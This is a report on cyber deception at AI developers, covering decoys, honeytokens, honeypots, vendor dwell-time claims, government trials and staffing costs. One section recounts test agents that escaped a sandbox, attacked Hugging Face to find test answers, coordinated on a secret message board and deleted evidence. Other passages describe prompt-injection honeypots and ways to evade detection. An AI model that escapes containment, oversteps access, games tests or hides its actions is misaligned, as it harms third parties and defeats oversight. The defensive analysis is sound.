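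An experiment with simulated insiders suggests how well decoys can work when people cannot test for them. Landsborough and colleagues describe students who played bankers approving loans and could earn a larger commission by improperly passing customers to a private lender. When 20 percent of the loan requests were fakes designed to attract this abuse, they were enough to expose all the misused loans. But the students faced much smaller consequences than employees who steal model weights, and they had no time to learn from colleagues which requests were fake. The result therefore supports using decoys against opportunistic insiders more than against insiders prepared by a state.

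The developer can also make real systems look like decoys. Suppose the test in the game still recognises every fake but mistakes half of the real keys for fakes. The intruder then tests only when between about 23 and 40 percent of the keys are fake, compared with 10 to 70 percent before. Landsborough and colleagues cite a game-theory model in which disguising both real and fake machines gave the defender a small advantage.

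Money that an AI developer spends on hardening its network may also make its decoys more convincing. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) had their AI attacker treat a machine as suspicious if it couldn't send data to an outside collector, because operators often restrict their honeypots in this way. The real machines in the experiment could send data freely. On a network with strict limits on outbound data, the real weight servers would also fail that check, so an attacker couldn't use it to tell them from decoys.

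### What testing costs the attacker

Testing for decoys takes effort even when it succeeds. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, the attacker had a limited budget for running its AI model and faced 20 machines, eight of them honeypots. It ranked each machine by the likely value of breaking in, less a penalty for the chance that it was fake, which is close to the trade-off in the game. It checked again after getting inside, but by then it had already spent part of its budget entering the decoys it could not identify from outside.

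*Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) measured how much decoys hinder an attacker in a different setting, where an AI agent searched software for vulnerabilities. Defenders had planted false vulnerabilities in the code. When the researchers told the agent that decoys might be present, it adapted its search, but about 30 percent of the text it generated was still about decoys. It confirmed 37.2 percent fewer real vulnerabilities than an agent given the same warning but no decoys. The agent also found fewer vulnerabilities in code without decoys when it was warned, presumably because it distrusted real ones.

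This is better evidence for bluffing than the Tularosa study provided, but it comes from one AI model searching code. A leading state can run the search for longer. Having to test for decoys matters more inside a developer's network, where each extra day raises the risk of discovery and a failed test may set off an alarm.

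## Whether decoys catch attacks run by AI agents

States can now hand much of an intrusion to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out one step after another. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that GTG-1002, a China-linked group, had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in this way. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, an entry in a public wiki, puts the number of the group's targets at about 30. It also describes a single operator, with no known link to a state, who used two AI platforms to attack nine Mexican government bodies over about seven weeks.

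The results of experiments on human attackers may not apply to agents. The red team in the case study kept attacking decoys partly because its members blamed their own typing, and the Tularosa participants had one day each. An agent doesn't get tired, and its operator can start a hundred more. Agents might hit more decoys than people do because they try more things. Decoys would then deserve a larger share of the budget than the human experiments suggest, but a smaller one if agents patiently check every object with little effort.

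### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The best-documented attack by AI agents happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, in a closed environment with some safeguards switched off. The agents broke out, reached the internet and attacked an outside company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, because they inferred that it might hold the answers to the test. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents joined the attack after finding one another on a secret message board that one of them had created.

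*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a company reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or nearly three a minute. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the agents spent about two and a half of those inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's technical report describes how an agent uploaded a dataset on 11 July that made a Hugging Face server return its own credentials. That afternoon an agent ran its first command on one of the servers. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator access to several clusters, the groups of machines that run Hugging Face's services.

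According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI system that sorts through security logs discovered the break-in by linking several weak signals. But the system didn't rate the alert as serious enough to page the on-call team, so the company lost "precious time", as it admits in a passage quoted by Cox (2026) in *Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach*. The break-in happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on Monday 13 July. According to Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*, Hugging Face's defences had also blocked numerous attempts over several days without anyone reacting. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and the company connected its agents to the break-in the next day.

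Neither company credits a decoy with the discovery. Hugging Face mentions "decoy activity", but it seems to mean misleading actions by the attackers. OpenAI has since said it is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research environment. They are one item in a long plan that is mostly tighter network isolation, stronger sandboxes and more monitoring.

### Whether these agents would have touched a decoy

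The agents used credentials freely. One found 14 Hugging Face keys in a public dataset, confirmed that they worked and posted them on the message board for the others. Later the agents collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging. The quickest way to find out whether a key works is to try it, and trying a honeytoken triggers an alert.

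Kaspersky notes that a single stored object held 136 keys. Suppose Hugging Face had added four fakes that looked just like the rest. An agent that tried 10 of the 140 keys at random would have had a 26 percent chance of using a fake. If it had tried 40, the chance would have been 74 percent, and if it had tried them all, it would certainly have used one. In practice, an agent looks at what each key is for and picks the ones it needs. Fake keys at an AI developer should therefore appear to open something a thief wants, such as the storage for model weights.

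Every destructive cloud command the agent sent was a dry run, which simulates an action without performing it, according to Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's analysis (Fortune, 2026). This caution would have protected Hugging Face's systems from damage, but it wouldn't have hidden the agent from a honeytoken, because a dry run still sends the key to the cloud provider.

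Other evidence suggests that agents keep going. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* independently analyzed more than 80,000 pieces of attack code that the agents left on public websites, and found that the agents ignored clear warnings that the data they were taking was sensitive. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes an intrusion, observed by the security firm Sysdig in May 2026, in which an AI-led attacker took two cloud credentials from a server, used them and copied a database in under an hour.

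However, the OpenAI agents' goal was to pass a test. They tried to delete some evidence of what they had done, but being caught would have harmed them far less than it would harm an intelligence service. A state can instruct its agents to leave unfamiliar keys alone, so they would probably touch fewer decoys than the July intrusion suggests.

Hugging Face also had a cheaper way to catch the agents, which used an internal machine's credentials from an outside machine. Kaspersky says a rule that flags this is simple to write and rarely raises false alarms. The rule covers every real key, so an attacker can't avoid it by working out which keys are fake. A developer should have it in place before planting honeytokens, which then help against an intruder who stays on machines where the keys belong.

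Cooperation between attacking agents could help defenders or attackers. When one agent shares a fake key it found and another uses it, the alert shows where the key was planted, even if the second agent has never been there. But an agent that recognises a decoy can warn the others just as easily. The attackers also worked from many short-lived machines, so blocking the one that touched a decoy might not have shut out the rest. The security team has to treat a single alert as a sign of a larger intrusion.

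### Experiments with automated attackers

An early experiment used much simpler programs than today's agents. Walter, Ferguson-Walter and Ridley (2021), in *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense*, added decoys to a Microsoft simulation of a nine-node network. They tested several attackers, including programs that learned by trial and error and one that tried any unused credential before doing anything else. Decoys and honeypots reduced the attackers' success, and they worked better near the point of entry than near the target. With decoys near the entry point, the program that tried credentials first never took over the whole network.

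That result fits the view that an attacker who tries everything is easy to catch. But the simulated decoys looked like copies of real machines, so they had no technical flaws for the programs to detect. The network was also tiny and had no active defender.

Tests on language models in 2026 had more mixed results. In the code-search experiment described earlier, decoys took up a good deal of a warned agent's effort. This supports the advice OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference in August that honeytokens slow agents down by making them uncertain about what they find. Cox, who quotes the advice, works for Tracebit, which sells decoys. But the agent that Cordeiro and colleagues briefed on known honeypots recognised nearly all of them.

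In both experiments, a little text changed how the agent behaved. A state can add everything it has learned about a decoy product to its agents' instructions with almost no effort. A human team would have to study the same material, remember it and apply it even when tired. This strengthens the case for home-made decoys over commercial ones.

Some decoys target the AI model itself. Reworr and Volkov's 2024 LLM Agent Honeypot hid instructions in a fake server's replies to expose AI agents that followed them. Mantis, from the same year, used hidden instructions to disrupt the attacking agent. A summary on daily.dev describes a more recent fake website of this kind, which recorded 58 requests in 19 minutes from a single address on the anonymity network Tor. The visitor changed tactics during the session and found fake credentials in comments in the page's code, which browsers don't display.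 It was probably an AI agent, but one visit isn't enough to estimate how many agents such a page would catch.

Tracebit is also testing what it calls context bombs, decoys containing text that should trigger the attacking model's safety rules and make it stop. Hugging Face's experience suggests this could work against commercial models. When the company tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines.

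A state can do the same. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that downloadable models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks and have safeguards that are easy to bypass. Context bombs may therefore stop a criminal who relies on a commercial service, but a developer shouldn't count on them against a state.

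### What the UK institute's network tests leave out

AISI also tests whether models can take over simulated company networks. Its December 2026 report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, found that both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run. AISI had hardened the network and had not deliberately left a way in, so the models had to do original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. Before April, no model had beaten even AISI's small, weakly defended network.

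This shows that hardening alone may not keep such agents out, which supports the assumption behind decoys that some intruders will get in. The result is limited even as a test of hardening, because a setup error gave the models extra starting access and AISI had turned off their safeguards.

It is much weaker evidence about whether the agents would have got through unnoticed, because the network had no active defenders. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI says that its simulated networks also lack defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. An agent on such a network can scan every machine and try every password without being stopped. On a real network, a security team might have cut the agent off in the first hour, or might have failed to act for a weekend, as happened at Hugging Face.

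A model's failure on a simulated network isn't reassuring either. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved AISI's hardest simulated network, but it was one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face intrusion, though the other carried out most of it.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is more relevant to stealth, because its short challenges include evading detection as well as attacking networks and finding flaws. The model solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once. But solving a challenge once in several attempts is a lenient standard, because an intruder who must not trigger a single alarm has to succeed the first time.

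### Agents that read before they act

An agent that acts slowly to stay as quiet as a careful human operator loses much of its speed advantage, so it can't try as many things as the July swarm did. The Hugging Face attackers took about 160 actions an hour. At ten actions a day, an agent would need almost five years to match their total.

Agents can, however, identify real targets by reading data that an intruder has already copied, without touching anything new. An agent could search a company's internal messages in hours for the names of the servers that staff actually use, a job that might take a human team months. The agents at Hugging Face searched its internal Slack messages for information about their test. A state's agents could find the real weights the same way, and would then need to touch far fewer objects to reach them. This is the greatest threat that AI agents pose to decoys,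 and fake machines do little to counter it. A developer could plant false information in the messages, such as a reference to a fake weights server, but the agent might notice that nobody else mentions it.

Cheap agents also make it easier to rehearse an attack. A state that has obtained a decoy product can build a copy of the target's network and attack it repeatedly until its agents stop setting off alarms. If each attempt cost $168, a thousand would cost $168,000, which is trivial for an OC5 operation. The real network will differ from the copy, and home-made tripwires are most likely to catch the agents where it does.

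AI agents strengthen the case for spending some of the security budget on a few tripwires. They let criminals and less capable states run broad, fast intrusions, and attackers who try many keys quickly are the most likely to use a fake one. A tripwire's alert has to reach someone at any hour or cut off access automatically, because the agents at Hugging Face became administrators in less than 13 hours.

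The case for a staffed deception programme is weaker against AI agents. The programme is partly meant to waste the intruder's time, but if engineers spend a day keeping a fake system believable, the attacker may lose only a few dollars of computing and can run other agents elsewhere in the meantime. The programme could still reveal what the attacker is looking for, but nobody has shown that agents would give away more than their human operators do.

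Developers can also use agents to test whether their own decoys work. OpenAI is already moving towards having its own models attack its systems continuously, and a developer could include decoys in such tests. It would run the agents on an isolated copy of its network, give half of them the full decoy documentation and the other half only a general warning, and count how many set off an alarm before reaching a stand-in for the weights. At AISI's median cost, 100 runs would come to about $17,000. If decoys caught 80 of the 100, the true rate for that type of agent would probably lie between 71 and 87 percent, a far more precise estimate than a test with three people and a manual can give.

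## Vendor claims and independent field trials

A security chief without test results from the company's own network will hear about decoys mostly from the firms that sell them. Vendors claim that decoys expose intruders within days instead of months, that almost none of the alerts are false, and that their products have worked against simulated attacks by state hackers. Much of their evidence comes from work they paid for or did themselves.

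### The survey behind the 5.5 days

Deception vendors have often advertised a dwell time of 5.5 days, a figure from a 2019 survey by Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a US research firm. The deception vendor Attivo Networks commissioned the survey, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Network Deception Techniques Cut Dwell Times, Says Report*. Companies that didn't use deception reported an average of 60.9 days, according to OODA Loop's article of the same title. Attivo announced a 91 percent reduction in dwell time in an August 2019 press release on Business Wire.

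EMA was more careful in its own announcement, which gave 5.5 days as the low figure for respondents who used deception and were very familiar with it. The average for all respondents, including non-users, was just under 32 days. The restriction to expert users may not matter much, though. OODA Loop reports that 55 percent of the firms used deception. If the other 45 percent averaged 60.9 days, users as a whole must have averaged about 8 days for the overall average to be 32.

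The larger problem is that EMA asked people how long intruders stayed in their networks, and many companies don't know. *Attackers dwelling in compromised networks for months* (Bushell-Embling, 2020) reports that in another Attivo survey a year later, 22 percent of respondents said they didn't track dwell time at all. In the same survey, 64 percent thought a dwell time of 100 days sounded right or too low, although EMA's respondents had reported an average of 32 days.

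EMA's research director called the result the most dramatic decrease her firm had ever documented. But the figures compare users with non-users, not the same companies before and after they installed decoys, and the users were probably already better defended. Lenny Zeltser, a security practitioner who likes deception, writes in *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?* (2026) that the market at large passed it over, apart from cheap deployments and some organisations with mature security programmes. Those organisations would find many intruders quickly without decoys. If he is right, EMA's sample was also unusual, because more than half of its firms used deception.

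Dwell time also leaves out intruders who are never found. Suppose ten intruders enter each of two companies. The first company has no decoys and finds five of them, after an average of 60 days. The second relies on decoys and catches two after 5 days, but never notices the other eight because they touched no decoys. The second company can truthfully report a dwell time of 5 days, compared with 60 at the first, even though it missed more intruders.

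### How the comparison changed

Attivo kept the 5.5-day figure but changed the baseline. In October 2019, Attivo Networks (2019) said that organisations using deception in general had achieved the 91 percent reduction, measured from an industry average of 78 days. By 2020, Security MEA was reporting a reduction of 90 to 97 percent, and it cited a median dwell time of 56 days and an average of 207 days to identify a breach. Comparing 5.5 days with those two figures gives almost exactly the advertised range.

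| Date of claim | Comparison figure | Reduction claimed | Reduction if users take 5.5 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2019 | 60.9 days (non-users in the survey) | 91% | 91% |
| October 2019 | 78 days (industry average) | 91% | 93% |
| 2020 | 56 days (median) and 207 days (average to identify a breach) | 90–97% | 90% and 97% |

The upper end of the claim therefore rose from 91 to 97 percent without new evidence that decoys had caught an intruder sooner. A second vendor, Illusive Networks, advertised a cut of more than 90 percent in *New Illusive Sponsored Research Finds Deception Technology Reduces Attacker Detection Time*, but it was promoting the same EMA research, so its announcement adds no independent support.

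### What incident investigators see

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, has better data on dwell time because its staff investigate break-ins themselves. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 and gives a median dwell time of 14 days, up from 11 a year earlier. This median isn't comparable with the survey's figure of 60.9 days, which is an average. If nine intrusions last 10 days each and one lasts 500 days, the median is 10 days and the average is 59.

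The long-term trend is a reason to distrust before-and-after claims. Mandiant's median dwell time was 146 days in 2015, according to Briefly's *M-Trends 2026*. It has since fallen by 90 percent, about as much as the vendors promise, although few organisations used deception in that period. Part of the fall probably reflects the growth of ransomware, since extortionists announce themselves. A company that installed decoys during that decade could easily have credited them with an improvement that would have happened anyway.

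The overall median is also the wrong figure for an AI developer to plan around. Endigest's summary of Mandiant's post puts dwell time at 122 days in cases involving espionage or North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise in the overall median largely to intruders who stay hidden for long periods, often in edge devices such as firewalls and remote-access equipment, where normal monitoring tools don't run. A decoy elsewhere on the network can catch an intruder in an edge device only when they move beyond it.

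Mandiant's data is limited too, because it covers only break-ins that somebody discovered and then asked the company to investigate. About 34 percent of the victims learned of the intrusion from an outsider, according to Briefly, which suggests that many others never learn of theirs. The published medians also don't separate victims with decoys from victims without them, so they can show that espionage often goes unnoticed for months but not whether decoys would have shortened that time.

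### How few alerts are false

Vendors usually argue that false alarms are rare instead of counting them. Zscaler, a security company that sells deception, describes its decoys as "pristine from legitimate touch or access". But scanners and coding agents can set off decoys too, and only a count over months can show how often they do. FDD (2021), a US think tank, describes a trial of decoys at a small nonprofit that lasted only one week. Even if a week passes without a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as three a week, at 95 percent confidence.

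The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which has no product to sell, supports the vendors' view. In September 2026 it published its first guidance on decoys. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, called them a "very low-cost but actually high-fidelity" way to detect intruders (Starks, 2026, *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers*). The guidance grew out of discussions with the agency's threat hunters and penetration testers. Their experience deserves more weight than vendors' marketing, but it's still professional judgement, and Butera gave no false-alarm rate.

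A buyer cannot judge a decoy by its false alarm rate alone, because a decoy placed where nobody looks will produce no false alarms and catch no intruders. A vendor that quotes the share of alerts that were genuine should also say how many known intruders set off no alert.

Some vendors inflate endorsements as well as numbers. In a 2026 brochure, Zscaler refers to a "90-day mandate to deploy deception" from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Zscaler's blog more accurately describes this as a recommendation to build a deception capability within 90 days, one of 11 priority actions in the association's briefing. More than 80 security chiefs and practitioners reviewed the briefing, so the recommendation has real support, but that support doesn't replace evidence from a trial.

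Zscaler also predicts that AI attackers will face a "hall of mirrors" in which they can't tell valuable targets from fakes. But when Cordeiro and colleagues briefed an AI attacker on open-source honeypots, it had little trouble telling them from real systems. A buyer should therefore ask to see a test against an attacker who has studied the product.

### Imitating Russian state hackers

Attivo also advertised results from tests that imitated attacks by two state hacking groups, APT29 and APT3. By its account, adding its decoys raised the detection rate of endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools, which watch individual computers for suspicious activity, by 42 percent on average. It's unclear whether this means percentage points, so an EDR tool that had caught half of an attacker's actions might now catch either 71 or 92 percent. SC Magazine's *Best Deception Technology* (2022) notes that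 Attivo ran the tests itself, using do-it-yourself kits based on MITRE's work. A vendor that tests its own product can learn which path the attack will take before choosing where to put the decoys.

MITRE's own evaluation was more independent. MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and its foundation, MITRE Engenuity, tests security products by imitating particular groups. The foundation published its first evaluation of deception products on 25 May 2022. According to SentinelOne, a participating vendor, the testers imitated APT29, a group attributed to the Russian government that reportedly broke into the Democratic National Committee in 2015. SentinelOne says the evaluation was about how deception can give analysts more reliable alerts, waste an attacker's time and money, and reveal the attacker's methods.

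Trend Micro's *MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK®Evaluationsの活用方法と注意点* (2022), a Japanese guide to MITRE's evaluations, explains that they don't rank or rate products and look only at how each one defends and detects after a break-in. A ranking would have made even less sense for the deception trial, because scores from tests tailored to each product wouldn't be comparable. CounterCraft, another participant, says the trial was exploratory and designed to help specialist vendors describe their strengths realistically. It had earlier called such trials "tailored, focused research projects".

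SentinelOne nevertheless presented the trial as a victory. Financial IT's *SentinelOne Pioneers Inaugural Deception MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK® Evaluation* (2022) reproduces the company's claim that it "leads in protection against sophisticated threats". SentinelOne based its case partly on being the only vendor of its type to take part.

Even without the marketing, an AI developer can't learn from the evaluation how often decoys would catch APT29. Testers imitate methods the group has used before, but the real group could change them once it suspected a decoy. With only one exercise per product, the developer also can't tell how much of the result came from the decoys rather than from luck or good placement. The evaluation can show a buyer what a product does when an intruder touches its decoys.

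### The British trials

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has run the broadest trials of deception outside the laboratory. Over about a year, it worked with 121 UK organisations and 14 commercial providers, and ran 10 product trials in settings from cloud services to industrial control equipment. According to ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics as the key*, the NCSC wanted to know whether deception helps organisations see what is happening on their networks, helps them search for hidden intruders and changes how attackers behave. The NCSC published five findings in December 2025.

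The most important finding for a budget is that most organisations lacked outcome-based metrics, which measure what decoys achieve rather than how many are installed. These organisations still believed that deception could offer real value, particularly in detecting new kinds of attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* reports that the NCSC found such metrics hard to produce and in need of development. The NCSC also found that without good data and a clear strategy, deception tools can generate noise instead of insight.

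The NCSC found that the industry uses its terms inconsistently, so buyers struggle to tell what vendors are offering. An AI developer could ask two vendors for "deception" and get a set of false keys from one and a staffed fake network from the other. The centre plans to standardise its own vocabulary. It also found a shortage of impartial advice and real case studies, which leaves beginners dependent on vendors.

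The NCSC also found that badly configured decoys may miss intruders, give the company false confidence or even open a way in. It therefore advises updating and tuning decoys regularly as networks change.

The last finding is that 90 percent of organisations prefer not to advertise their use of deception. The NCSC thinks they may be missing an opportunity, because some research suggests that attackers become less confident when they believe decoys are present. The Tularosa experiment gives only weak support for this, since its warned and unwarned participants did about equally well against the same decoys. An AI developer gains a lot from keeping the types and locations of its decoys secret, but little from hiding that it has them, since a state will assume it does anyway.

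The NCSC concluded that deception can work and called its limited use "a missed opportunity". But it gave no detection rate, no count of false alarms and no comparison with similar organisations that had no decoys. It published the deception findings in a blog post, whereas its earlier trials of tools that map an organisation's exposed systems led to a full report, *Active Cyber Defence 2 ASM experiment*, which describes how it ran the experiments. *Beyond the Perimeter*, published by the security company Horizon3.ai, presents the deception trials as "impartial, real-world validation". The NCSC was impartial, but its trials provide little validation without outcome measures.

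Even with good measures, 121 organisations may be too few. If capable intruders got into 5 percent of them in a year, there would be about six intrusions. If decoys caught four of those, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 22 to 96 percent. The NCSC aims for much larger numbers, including 200,000 simple decoys in cloud environments and two million honeytokens. At that scale, it could eventually see enough real intrusions to estimate how well decoys work, provided that participants also report the intrusions that no decoy caught.

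The NCSC's advice on urgent threats starts with exposing less to the internet and patching within hours, not with deception. It gave IT teams this advice after two OpenAI models took over the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

### A test that would settle the claim

An AI developer can't wait for enough real thefts to show whether its decoys work, so it has to stage them. In *CISA wants critical infrastructure orgs and smaller security teams to start using*, Zorz (2026) reports that CISA already advises organisations to test and refine their decoys with red teams. A few changes would turn such an exercise into an experiment.

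The developer would hire several red teams whose members have worked on state operations. Each team would get a foothold in the network, the documentation that a state could buy or steal, and weeks or months to work. Its target would be a worthless file the same size as the weights, stored and guarded in the same way. Most of the fee would depend on reaching the file undetected, which would give the testers some of a spy's reasons to be patient. Governments could help find suitable teams. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, describes a new British scheme for simulated attacks on the country's most critical organisations.

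For each attack, someone outside the security team would toss a coin to decide whether decoy alerts reached the response team as usual or went into a sealed log. The attackers would see the same network either way, so any difference in how often they got caught would come from the alerts. The response team mustn't know that an attack is under way or which way the coin fell. One trusted person would have to watch the sealed log, in case a real intruder touches a decoy during the test.

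Sealing the log wouldn't show whether decoys slow or deter attackers. To measure that, the developer could remove all decoys for some attacks while telling every team that decoys might be present. It should also use the engineering time saved in those periods for another form of detection, such as rules that flag real credentials in unusual places, because a security chief has to compare decoys with the next best use of the same engineers.

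Trials should measure whether the response team identifies and cuts off the intruder before he first reads the file standing in for the weights. Dwell time is a poor substitute because five days is excellent if the thief needs a month to reach the weights, but useless if he needs two days. Trials should count every attack, including those in which the intruder touches no decoy, and should count an alert that staff ignored until after the theft as a failure.

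A test with few attacks can reliably detect only a large benefit from decoys. If decoys raised the share of attacks stopped in time from 30 to 60 percent, the developer would need more than 40 attacks with live alerts and as many without to show it reliably. Each attack takes several weeks, so no single company is likely to stage that many. If decoys raised the share from 10 to 80 percent, ten of each would be enough, and five developers could stage four attacks apiece.

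A smaller test can still rule out a poor product. If ten teams in a row reach the stand-in without touching a decoy, probably fewer than about 30 percent of such attackers would touch one. AI agents could add hundreds of cheap runs on a copy of the network, but those runs wouldn't test whether tired staff respond to an alert at night.

No hired team matches an OC5 operation, the top of the scale. Decoys that fail against testers who have the manual would almost certainly fail against an OC5 operation too. If the decoys succeed, the developer has good evidence that they would work against criminals and ordinary state operations, but it would need a government to lend it operators to learn much about how they would perform against OC5.

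## What deception costs to run inside an AI developer

Money is unlikely to limit how many decoys a leading AI developer can run. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, and reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. A deception budget of $1 million a year would be less than 0.001 percent of the $131 billion. Anthropic has also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, but decoys cost too little to interfere with that spending.

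Staff time is scarcer than money, and decoys would need the same engineers as other security work. Anthropic had planned to finish the first phase of its most ambitious security research by 15 May 2026, but it moved the date to 30 September to put the resources into general hardening, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. A company with that much cash would presumably have hired more people if it could have found them in time.

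### How large the security team is

At SL3, RAND asks for two dozen security staff or 5 percent of headcount, whichever is larger, so the 5 percent figure applies to any developer with more than 480 employees. A developer with 3,000 employees, for example, would need 150 security staff. That already exceeds the 100 or so that RAND asks for at SL4, so a company of this size could move up to SL4 without a bigger team. The team would need more experience, though, because RAND asks for at least one person with hands-on experience of state-level hacking, in attack or defence, at SL3 and at least ten at SL4.

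The 5 to 10 percent that Anthropic expected in 2025, which included closely related work, would give the same company 150 to 300 people.

The newest staffing figure, from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), describes a temporary surge. In early April the company concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, so it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. By early summer most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. They had reduced standing access to systems that hold weights, blocked outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default and retired old configurations. The company does not list decoys among the results. A developer that has to stop product work to finish basic security work has few engineers to spare for fake servers.

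### The work involved

An engineer first decides which intruder a decoy should catch, what the decoy should look like and what should trigger it, then places it where that intruder is likely to look. After that, someone has to connect the alarms to the on-call team, investigate each alert and update the decoys whenever the real systems change. The team also has to trigger the decoys periodically to check that they work, and keep the plan secret from most staff.

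Keeping decoys secret takes effort because AI developers share a lot of information internally. For example, Anthropic gives the unredacted version of its roadmap to every full-time employee, whereas a decoy plan would have to go to far fewer people. The company also plans to have central development records by January 2027. If engineers build decoys with their ordinary tools, anyone who can search those records may be able to find the decoys.

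The table below estimates the first year's labour for 50 tripwires, mostly false keys, and for five high-interaction honeypots. The figures are assumptions, not measurements.

| Work | 50 tripwires (days) | Five high-interaction honeypots (days) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | 10 | 80 |
| Placement | 5 | 20 |
| Keeping decoys current | 12 | 220 |
| Connecting alerts to the on-call team | 5 | 10 |
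| Investigating alerts or watching intruders | 3 | 220 |
| Testing | 10 | 60 |
| Keeping the plan secret | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 630 |

If a full-time employee works 220 days a year, the tripwires take less than a quarter of one person's time and the honeypots take the full time of almost three people. In a security team of 150, that is about 0.15 percent and 1.9 percent of the labour. If the tripwires took three times as long as estimated, they would still need less than one full-time employee.

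Software adds little to the cost of tripwires. Canarytokens, the honeytoken service that researchers found easy to fingerprint, is open source, and an engineer who wants something less recognisable can write a short script to generate false keys. High-interaction honeypots are expensive because they must be safe, realistic, interesting to an intruder and up to date. Ferguson-Walter writes that this effort makes them too costly for many networks, and that some organisations have neither the staff nor the wish to study attackers. She considers simple decoys and honeytokens a better fit for most.

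The estimate for honeypots is also too low, because 220 days of watching covers only office hours. Somebody who works 40 hours a week can watch for less than a quarter of the week's 168 hours. Continuous watching would take more than four people, before allowing for holidays and sick leave. The developer could set the honeypot to cut intruders off automatically outside office hours, but would then learn little from anyone who arrives at night, or at a weekend as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

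A staffed programme also needs people who have dealt with state operations, because others may not understand what an intruder in a honeypot is looking for. RAND wants at least ten such people at SL4, and they could instead be testing the interfaces to the weights or hunting for intruders on real machines. Assigning three of the ten to deception would take up nearly a third of the team's scarcest skill, even if it barely changed the headcount.

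### How many alerts are real

As an illustration, suppose a developer plants 500 decoys, each of which produces 0.02 false alerts a month, and a real intruder trips one decoy every four years. The team would receive 10 false alerts a month, or 480 in four years, so about one alert in 480 would be real.

Each decoy in this example produces only one false alert every 50 months, yet 99.8 percent of the alerts are false because intrusions are so rare. For half the alerts to be real, each decoy could produce only one false alert every 2,000 years. This matters to buyers when a vendor describes decoy alerts as high-confidence.

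Decoys are still practical because the total number of alerts is small. Ten alerts a month, at two hours each, take 20 hours, or about an eighth of one analyst's time. With 50 decoys instead of 500, the team would get one false alert a month, the rate used to calculate the three days in the table. With so few alerts, an analyst can call the person whose account touched the decoy and ask what they were doing.

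Anomaly detection raises far more alerts than deception does. At SL3, RAND asks developers to look for signs such as jumps in outgoing data, changes in traffic patterns and unusually long connections. Legitimate research probably causes many of these. If such a system raised 3,000 alerts a month and an analyst spent only five minutes on each, the work would take 250 hours a month, or more than one and a half full-time analysts. If it also caught one intruder in four years, one alert in 144,000 would be real.

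| Illustrative system | False alerts a month | Analyst hours a month | Share of alerts that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 decoys, one intruder caught in 40 years | 1 | 2 | 1 in 480 |
| 500 decoys, one intruder caught in 4 years | 10 | 20 | 1 in 480 |
| Anomaly detection, one intruder caught in 4 years | 3,000 | 250 | 1 in 144,000 |

The first row assumes that a tenth as many decoys catch a tenth as many intruders, but good placement could do much better. The comparison also leaves out that anomaly detection, unlike decoys, watches the real systems and might notice an intruder who never touches a decoy. At SL4, RAND wants a developer to investigate every communication that doesn't match a known pattern, and either add it to the list of legitimate patterns or treat it as a breach. As the list grows, anomaly detection should produce fewer false alerts. A team can also reduce false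 decoy alerts by finding and correcting the outdated script or misleading document that caused each one.

An analyst who has closed 480 harmless alerts may close the next one too quickly. Anthropic found a similar problem in work unrelated to intruders, where human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives. As a result, those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

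Regular tests can help with this. If a colleague secretly sets off one decoy a month in a way that looks like an intrusion, the analysts will see 529 alerts over four years, including 48 tests and one real intruder. To them, about one alert in 11 then requires a full response. The tests also show whether the decoys still work.

The team can also give priority to accounts that touch more than one decoy. If the 10 false alerts a month came at random from 1,000 equally active accounts, two would come from the same account within a day only about once in 25 years. An intruder exploring the network could easily touch two decoys in an hour. However, the calculation assumes that false alerts are independent, and an AI agent that searches a whole file system can cause a dozen false alerts in one run by touching a dozen decoys.

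### AI agents, researchers and changing clusters

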